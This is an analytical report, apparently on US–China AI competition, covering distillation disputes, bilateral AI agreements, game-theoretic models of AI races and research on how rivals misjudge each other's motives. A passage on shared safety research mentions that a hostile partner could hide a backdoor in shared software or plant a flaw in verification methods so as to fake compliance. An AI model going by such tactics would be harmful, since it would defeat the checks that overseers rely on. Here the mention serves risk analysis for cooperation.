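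The military argument is similar. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". If a lead in AI could decide a war, a country that slowed down because of a promise it couldn't check would risk its security. Even a trustworthy Chinese developer would offer only limited reassurance, because its government could overrule it. This is the best reason for judging Chinese developers as a group, even though doing so is unfair to some of them.

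If this is right, hostility towards China is high because a Chinese victory would be very bad, and politer language would not make restraint much safer. Villain framing would then result from a real conflict. But a Chinese official can make a similar argument about American developers, and could cite the Pentagon's demand to use AI models for "all lawful purposes". Both sides could be right about what the other might do with a decisive lead and still be worse off for racing.

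The argument supports keeping a lead and guarding the most capable models, but it hardly supports withholding a warning about an accident that could hurt both countries. Amodei himself supports chip controls and also proposes different levels of agreement with authoritarian governments.

### Copying by distillation

The most specific accusation against Chinese developers concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" model on the useful answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a simple case in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict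 the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of relying on distillation as the main way they develop AI, rather than as an addition to their own research, according to CyberScoop. The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

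Those details are criticism of conduct, because an investigator can check an account or a log of requests. But the agencies also called the campaigns "aggressive, malicious" and said they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", the Associated Press (2026) reported. "Malicious" is a claim about motive, and a company that wants a cheaper model may not wish anyone harm. The claim about government awareness extends the complaint from six companies to a state. That claim may be accurate, but it makes the dispute harder to settle, because a company that closes its fake accounts still cannot prove that its government was unaware of them.

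China's commerce ministry replied the next day with its own villain framing. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations had no legal basis and further proved that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly over computing power. The spokesperson attributed the accusations to American "anxiety and double standards", saying that American companies also use distillation and that some had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions". Its defence of distillation as a normal practice did not address the alleged fake accounts.

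The ministry had a point about double standards. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, which anyone can download. Still, using a published model is different from using false accounts to get around a ban.

Chinese commentators have also looked for hidden motives in American diplomacy, treating a request for safety talks as a sign of weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September that the Trump administration wanted to talk about AI because it feared that China was getting ahead. They noted that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

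In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, and that the government encouraged it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But the government did not tell companies in these documents to distil American models. The review supports the agencies' claim that the practice is widespread more than it supports the idea that Beijing directs it against American companies.

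Sources also disagree about how much China gains from distillation. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The disagreement affects how risky it would be for the United States to slow AI development. If distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, Chinese developers can catch up with American ones but will find it hard to get far ahead, and an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. The agencies' account therefore weakens the common argument that the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research, as the two insiders suggest, a one-sided American slowdown would be riskier.

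Distillation may also discourage developers from sharing safety information. A developer who fears copying has good reason to limit access to its models and show less of their reasoning, which makes the models harder for outsiders to test. That problem would remain even if everyone stopped using words like "malicious".

In private, the two governments discussed the same complaint more calmly. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended the technique but said they were open to acting against real theft, according to a US official familiar with the exchange, though they made no concrete commitments. The complaint was narrow enough that Chinese officials could at least agree to it in principle.

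### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. That November the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Donald Trump's return to office interrupted these talks. The two governments planned new ones for September 2026, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first AI dialogue between the countries under Trump.

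Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the meeting had helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

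The September summit in Washington took place less than three weeks after the three agencies called Chinese companies' conduct malicious. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

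Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military action should be left to AI alone. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said that competition would not affect the military agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

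The two governments reached these agreements despite harsh language, and warmer language did not lead to deeper ones. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The agreements required little of either government, and neither promised to delay a model, open a data centre to inspectors or give up any revenue. They show that villain framing can coexist with the easiest kinds of cooperation, but they provide little evidence about restraint in the AI race.

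The officials mostly attribute the limits on cooperation to interests or principles. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Earlier that year, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, this objection would apply to standards led by Canada or France as well as China, so a better opinion of Chinese developers would not remove it.

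China's commerce ministry blames American efforts to monopolise computing power. Bucknall and colleagues also note that the chip controls have affected cooperation on AI. The people who blame rhetoric are mostly outside the negotiations, such as Sacks and the Chinese participant she heard in Shanghai. They may see something officials miss or would rather not admit, since few negotiators will blame a failure on their own government's language. But export controls and American opposition to global rules explain most of the known limits on cooperation, even without rhetoric.

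### Safety work that rivals could share

Scientists have been less affected by the rivalry. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in 2017, the year when, according to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China took hold. China kept that position in the following years, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

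Bucknall and colleagues asked which technical safety work two governments could share if each thought the other might take advantage of it. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks. It could also let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The researchers compared these risks across four areas of research, using their own judgement and examples from past cooperation.

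Verification was found to suit cooperation between rivals because it usually means confirming something a developer has already claimed. A method for proving how much computing power went into training a model need not reveal how to build a better model. The main danger is that a partner plants a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Developing the method in the open and paying people to find flaws would reduce that danger. Inspectors could also learn too much inside a data centre, so governments might limit their measurements, just as the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of cameras on observation flights.

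Shared protocols also looked relatively safe, since they mostly write down what all sides already know. They include standards for securing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model) and rules for reporting accidents. The risk is political, because governments and companies often use standards bodies to favour their own products.

Sharing infrastructure is harder because a computing cluster for safety research can also train dangerous models, and a partner could hide a backdoor in common software. The risk of joint testing depends on the subject. Two governments could safely compare methods for detecting biased answers, but testing a model's ability to attack computer networks might reveal sensitive knowledge. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also make it more useful. For example, asking a model to "think step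 by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers have since built it into some of their products.

None of this requires either government to think well of the other. Bucknall and colleagues assume that a partner may cheat, and look for projects in which it would gain little by doing so. They do not measure the benefits, so the safest projects may not be the most useful. One of their suggestions is a common definition of an AI incident, which would fill the gap the White House left in September. The two countries could write one without revealing how their models work.

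## How beliefs about a rival change the incentive to cut corners

Bucknall and colleagues looked for safety projects that would do little damage if a partner cheated. Other researchers have built small mathematical models of the race itself. These models can show when a developer's opinion of its rival changes how much risk it takes, and which part of the decision that opinion has to affect. They are useful for this purpose, although the percentages they produce are not forecasts.

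### Enmity and the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

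In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning in this way is worth almost s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth 1 − e if the leader's AI works, which has probability s, so it is worth (1 − e)s on average. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

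(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the follower to overtake, which is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derive it, as the no-luck case of a broader model in which luck can help decide the race.

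With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.6, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can choose total safety and the risk disappears. The leader can't be safer at an enmity of 0.6 because the follower would then prefer to win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, for example, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.24.

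The formula gives these risks of disaster for smaller and larger leads:

| Lead (D) | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

In a very close race, the risk is high even between teams that only mildly dislike each other, so more enmity adds little. With a large lead, only extreme enmity creates any risk. Enmity matters most at intermediate leads, where the early increases add the most risk. At a lead of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 50 percentage points of risk, and raising it from 0.6 to 1 adds only 20. If this is roughly right, villain framing does more harm between developers that still get along than between those that already hate each other.

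The leader wins all of these races, and it cuts corners only to stop the follower from overtaking. The e in the formula is therefore the follower's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the leader's enmity toward the follower does not affect the result. So if American developers are ahead, Chinese fears of an American victory affect how safely the leader develops AI more than American fears of a Chinese victory do. An American plan that declares a race for "global dominance" could do harm by frightening the developers who are behind.

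*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can also wait until they understand a technology better. The follower plays a similar role in this model. A capable follower cuts corners if the rivals are highly adversarial, but if they are only moderately adversarial, it holds back unless it catches up. A small change in hostility may have no effect, or it may make the follower willing to gamble.

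Doubting the leader's competence can have the same effect as disliking the leader. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this case, but suppose the follower has an enmity of only 0.3 and believes that the leader's precautions work half as well as the leader thinks. The follower then values the leader's victory at 0.35s instead of 0.7s, as it would with an enmity of 0.65. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety falls from 1 to about 0.46. A charge of carelessness can therefore make a race more dangerous even if nobody calls the leader evil. But the leader can answer that charge by showing the follower its test results, which would do little to persuade a follower that thinks the leader is evil.

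Enmity in these models also covers more than hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it might be high because of an existing rivalry or because the prize is large. As an example of rivalry, the American government accepted risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume it would have accepted less risk if the other country had been Britain. The size of the prize matters even between bitter enemies. Two of them developing a slightly better fighter jet have little reason to cut corners, because losing would do them little harm.

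Villain framing could affect how hostile developers feel toward a rival, but it can't do much about the size of the prize. The same number in a model can represent either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same payoffs as Armstrong and colleagues for winning and losing safely, but calls the number the size of the winner's advantage instead of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies enmity to companies, and notes that a company may mind losing less if being first brings only a modest advantage. Companies could reduce that part of enmity by agreeing to share the winner's profits, even if they still despised each other.

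### Hidden capabilities and more teams

Real developers do not know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. They drew each capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is 1, abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the whole difference between the weakest possible team and the strongest. Their formulas then give these average risks:

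| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk whatever the teams know. When capabilities are hidden, every team's enmity affects the risk, because any of them might be behind. The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race.

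Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows any capabilities, the safety level is µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, so adding a third team lowers safety as much as raising enmity between the original two by 50%. Villain framing can therefore also do harm by leading people to found new developers, as distrust of existing ones helped to produce both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the model gives all teams the same attitudes, so it can't represent a founder's hope that the new company will be more careful than the old ones. Extra teams also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

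Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that whether rivals should reveal their capabilities depends on how reliably a small lead wins the race. They compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which everyone's is public. When capabilities are public, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut corners to win. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, so openness makes the race safer, but openness can make the race more dangerous when even a tiny lead is decisive.

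Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40.

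This shows that a false belief about a rival's strength can speed up a race even if the belief about its character stays the same. Altman's warning to American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was a claim of that kind. But the missile race is limited evidence for this effect. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

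Knowing how strong a rival is is different from knowing whether it has slowed down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that breaks an agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A developer could tell its rivals that it has paused without disclosing everything its models can do.

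### Expected conduct in an assurance game

Villain framing can also change what a developer expects its rival to do. Suppose that two developers each decide whether to race or to restrain themselves, and that the first one's payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

The rival has the same payoffs. This is an assurance game, because each developer does best by restraining itself if the other does too. If the first developer thinks the rival will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. When p is 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If p falls to 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the developer races even though its fear of losing hasn't changed.

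Askell and colleagues write this comparison in a general form and draw five conditions for cooperation from it. The first is high trust, meaning a high p. The others concern the four payoffs:

- **Shared upside:** both developers gain a lot if both restrain themselves.
- **Low exposure:** a developer loses little if it alone holds back.
- **Low advantage:** a developer gains little by racing while the other holds back.
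- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both race.

In the example, improving any one of these four payoffs by one point lowers the trust required for restraint from 2/3 to 1/2. A developer whose trust had fallen to 0.6 would then restrain itself again, even though its opinion of its rival had not improved. Verification can help in this way, since a developer that discovers cheating early loses less by having held back. Askell and colleagues add that trust and payoffs affect each other, because a rival that has more to gain from cooperating is also more likely to cooperate.

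In the same game, enmity can make a developer less willing to restrain itself. Askell and colleagues connect enmity with exposure, since holding back alone is worse for a developer that dreads its rival's victory. Suppose that villain framing lowers the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to −2. It should also lower the payoff when both race, but by less, because the developer might still win. If that payoff falls from 2 to 1, the developer needs a trust of at least 3/4 to restrain itself. A developer with a trust of 0.7 would have restrained itself before but now races, even though it expects the same conduct from its rival.

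The effect is larger if mutual restraint only delays the contest and the hated rival could still win it, because enmity then also lowers the payoff of 4 for mutual restraint. If that payoff falls to 3, restraint is never better than racing, and is equally good only if the developer is certain that its rival will hold back. If it falls below 3, the developer would race even with that certainty. Enough enmity could therefore turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which no reassurance about the rival's conduct would help.

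Greed can have the same effect without any enmity. If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 in the original payoffs, perhaps because the market has grown, restraint is still worth 4p, but racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Racing is then better at every level of trust, so in a single round, a developer's beliefs about its rival's trustworthiness don't change its best choice. Even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back.

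Beliefs can matter again if the game repeats. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may resemble a stag hunt. Suppose that after each round there is an even chance of another, and that each developer either races throughout or starts with restraint and switches permanently to racing once the other races. Over the whole game, a developer that starts with restraint expects 8 points against a rival that does the same and 2 against one that races throughout. A developer that races throughout expects 7 and 4 against the same two rivals. Starting with restraint therefore gives the higher expected score if the chance that the rival will do so too is above 2/3, the same threshold as in the assurance game. This depends on the rounds continuing. If one developer could soon gain a permanent lead, it would have little reason to fear what its rival did afterwards.

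Villain framing can encourage a developer to cut corners by making a rival's victory look worse or its restraint look less likely, but only under some payoffs. If the developer would make the same choice whatever it thought of the rival, the framing has no effect.

### Which payoffs AI developers face

In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. But that is also true in an assurance game, where restraint alone earned 0 and racing earned 2. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each would still race when all the others slowed down.

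At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis if he would support a pause as long as all his competitors joined it, and he said "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These answers fit an assurance game. But they don't commit either man to anything, and a chief executive who secretly planned to keep racing would have every reason to say the same.

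*Racing to Ruin* also comes closest of these models to including a villain. Its two companies would each prefer to stop development if the other stopped, but each fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may stop together or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

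The amount of trust companies need can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company that keeps racing can expect disaster after one unit of time, and it takes two units on average to notice that a rival has stopped. By their formulas, stopping together becomes possible once each company thinks there is about a 9% chance that the other is rational. At about 17%, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and hope that the other follows. These figures are low because continuing to race is so dangerous in this example. A fall in trust from 80% to 60%, which reversed the decision in the assurance game, would still leave stopping first worthwhile here. To change that, villain framing would have to lower a company's estimate of the chance that its rival is rational to below about 17%.

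In some models, beliefs about a rival matter even less. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every company equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a company compares leading with following. Greater danger therefore does not deter companies from racing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), safety affects a country's payoff only by slowing that country's own progress. The model also includes a "rivalry coefficient", which resembles enmity because it measures how much a country minds its opponent's capability, but the country would cut safety even if this coefficient were zero.

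*The Manhattan Trap* describes an assurance game instead. It differs from *Strategic Preemption* mainly in its assumption about what a government or company gains by going first. A developer that doubts the danger may be in a prisoner's dilemma while its more worried rival is in an assurance game, and being more civil to each other would not settle their disagreement about the danger.

### What the models leave out

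In these models, the researcher sets the levels of enmity and trust, so the models can show what happens when those levels change but not whether an insult changes them. Askell and colleagues warn against unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric because it could become self-fulfilling. They describe how, when one company visibly loses trust in another, the second has reason to trust the first less. This is a plausible way for words to lower p, but they do not measure the effect.

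The best experimental evidence among these studies comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. People based their choices on their opponent's previous behaviour and their own position in the race, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This supports the idea that expected conduct matters, but the evidence concerns what rivals do, so it does not show that describing a rival as hostile would have the same effect as a hostile act.

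In the models, each company or country is also a single player with one opinion. In practice, a chief executive may privately trust a rival that the staff would refuse to work with after years of villain framing. Armstrong and colleagues also fix each team's capability in advance, but a team's view of its rivals may affect whom it can hire. OpenAI's founders, for example, used the moral high ground to recruit. If villain framing helps a follower hire good people and cuts the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.15, the risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.6 rises from 50% to 75%, even if the follower's opinion of the leader stays the same.

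A low opinion of a rival may also be correct. In a single round of the assurance game, a developer loses more by wrongly trusting its rival (it gets 0 instead of 2) than by wrongly distrusting it (3 instead of 4). But misplaced distrust also hurts the rival, which held back and gets 0 instead of 4. Together, the two developers lose five points when distrust is misplaced but only one when trust is misplaced, because the racing rival then gets 3 instead of 2.

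These calculations concern how fast or how carefully a developer works. They are of little use for studying how developers share safety information or agree on standards, because precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model only slow a team down, and teams can't learn them from each other. The models also don't explain where a developer's opinion of its rival comes from. They leave out any tendency to judge a rival's motives more harshly than one's own, which could make trust too low even before anyone calls a rival a villain.

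## Why people judge a rival's motives more harshly than their own

People in a conflict tend to think that their own side is motivated by loyalty and the other side by hatred. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) named this tendency and measured it in five studies of Americans, Israelis and Palestinians. If AI developers think the same way, they may suspect a rival of malice before anyone accuses it, and villain framing would then confirm that suspicion.

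### Loyalty on one side, hatred on the other

In the first study, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated what motivates a party when it clashes with its opponents. Waytz and colleagues asked some of them, chosen at random, about their own party and the rest about the other one. Three questions concerned "love", meaning empathy, compassion or kindness towards the party's own people. Three concerned "hate", meaning dislike, indifference or hatred towards its opponents. In the next two studies, Israelis and Palestinians explained why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. These were the average ratings:

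| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Americans (scale 1–7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis (scale 1–4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians (scale 1–4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups said their own side was motivated more by love than by hate, and said the opposite about the other side. The Palestinians attributed almost as much hate as love to their own side. Waytz and colleagues suggest that a group with less power may find it more acceptable to express anger.

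Some of the ratings Israelis and Palestinians gave must be wrong, but the surveys don't show which. People may think too badly of their opponents, too well of themselves, or both. Hatred is also a motive in some conflicts. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm had sports fans and party supporters play games in which they could keep their money, help their own group or act against the other one. Hate played a part when the enmity was strong and the conflict was about morals. It played a larger part when people could hurt the other group by withholding money than when they had to do active harm. Keeping a safety finding from a rival developer is also a form of withholding, so dislike may affect information sharing more than it affects open hostility.

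People who feel threatened by a rival group tend to judge its motives more harshly. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) surveyed two samples of American partisans, of 635 and 641 people, and found that they judged the other party's motives more harshly than their own party's. The same pattern appeared three months later when 500 people from the second sample were surveyed again. Those who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives but no better of their own party's. Threat accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings of the other party in the first sample and 9% in the second. Because the study measured threat without manipulating it, the harsh view may have come first. If threat does come first, a developer could grow suspicious of a rival simply because the rival is ahead, without hearing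 any insults.

*People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* found, however, that Americans thought worse of the other party's intelligence than of its morals. The equivalent charge among AI developers would be incompetence, which is easier to answer than malice.

### Whether the harsh view reduces willingness to compromise

In their fourth study, Waytz and colleagues asked 498 Israelis why a typical Palestinian supported rocket fire, and scored each person on how much more they attributed this support to hate than to love. People with higher scores were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal (−0.15). They were also more likely to think that Palestinians could not change their basic character (0.27).

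For one set of questions, the Israelis imagined that their government had frozen settlement building and dismantled illegal outposts without asking for anything in return. Those who saw more hate were less likely to expect Palestinians to take this as a serious step towards peace, and more likely to expect them to treat it as a victory and attack again (−0.26 on the combined questions). Someone who expects that response has little reason to make such a concession.

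These links are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means the score accounts for about 5% of the differences in willingness to negotiate. Causation could also run the other way, since a person who opposes a peace deal because of land or religion may find it convenient to believe the other side is full of hate.

The fifth study was an experiment, so it gives better evidence about cause. Waytz and colleagues told 331 American partisans that their answers about the opposing party would be compared with that party's own answers. About half of them, chosen at random, were offered a chance to earn $12 for accuracy. Without the offer, people rated their opponents' motives at 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. The offer reversed this pattern, with ratings of 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love.

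But the bonus rewarded people for predicting how their opponents would describe themselves, so a Democrat could guess that Republicans would describe themselves kindly and still not believe it. Optimism about resolving disputes did rise a little, from 3.14 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale, and people became slightly less convinced that their opponents' character was fixed. Willingness to negotiate, the measure closest to cooperation, did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

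### What each side thinks the other thinks of it

A developer also has to guess how its rivals see it. Psychologists call a group's belief about how another group sees it a meta-perception. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) tested how accurate these beliefs are in seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants in all.

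In Lees and Cikara's first experiment, 408 Democrats and Republicans read about one party trying to change a rule to the other's disadvantage, for example by making a sitting governor from the other party disclose tax records. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it and reported how much they disliked it themselves. The estimates were too high, by enough to turn a true average of 50 out of 100 into a guess of about 82. In a later sample of 536 people, matched to the American population, the equivalent guess was about 68.

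Participants made much the same mistake even when they read only about "Party A" and "Party B", so some of the pessimism seems to come from the idea of two groups competing. The mistake did not appear in every case, though. In an experiment with 286 people about policies that favoured one sex, women overestimated men's displeasure, but men estimated women's displeasure about right, because the women really were more upset. When 499 partisans read about a party giving up an advantage, Lees and Cikara found no sign that they misjudged the other side's response. By analogy, AI developers may exaggerate how much a rival resents a competitive move but still judge correctly how it would receive an offer to share test results.

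People who expected more anger from the other party also believed more strongly that it was deliberately obstructing the political process. To correct the mistake, Lees and Cikara told some of 1,122 partisans the other party's true average reaction. These participants' ratings of deliberate obstruction were about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, and the effect was larger for people whose guesses had been further off. Lees and Cikara could no longer detect the effect a week later, though the follow-up may have had too few respondents to show a small one.

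Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using group divisions that mattered locally. Broadly, people again overestimated the other group's negativity, and telling them how negative it actually was again made them less suspicious of its motives. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to American politics, though the study doesn't show how long a correction lasts.

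Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* that people who misjudge the other side's opinion also tend to be more hostile towards it. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a more direct case from research on Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel. Large majorities of both groups opposed violence between them, but each group greatly underestimated the other's opposition. When researchers showed people how strongly the other group opposed violence, their own opposition grew.

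### A race that neither side wants

The same kind of mistake could keep an arms race going between governments that would both rather stop. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) argued that the nuclear arms race was better described as what he called a perceptual dilemma than as a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each side would most like both to disarm but believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed. Plous surveyed the US Senate and a group of stand-ins for Soviet political leaders, and reviewed both governments' public declarations.

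The assurance game from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose that two developers both have the payoffs in the middle column, but each believes that its rival has those in the right-hand column:

| Outcome for the developer | Its real payoff | What its rival thinks the payoff is |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 4 |
| It races and the rival restrains itself | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
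| It restrains itself and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The only difference is in the second row. Each developer expects the other to race, because a developer that earned 5 by racing alone would race whatever the other did. Against a rival that races, restraint earns 0 and racing earns 2, so both race, although both wanted the outcome worth 4. Each then sees the other racing, as it predicted. To an outsider, the two behave exactly like players in a prisoner's dilemma.

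Even a partial mistake about a rival's motives can lead a developer to race. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival's payoffs are like its own, and that a rival with different payoffs would certainly race. The developer will still race, because 60% is below the two-thirds this game requires for cooperation.

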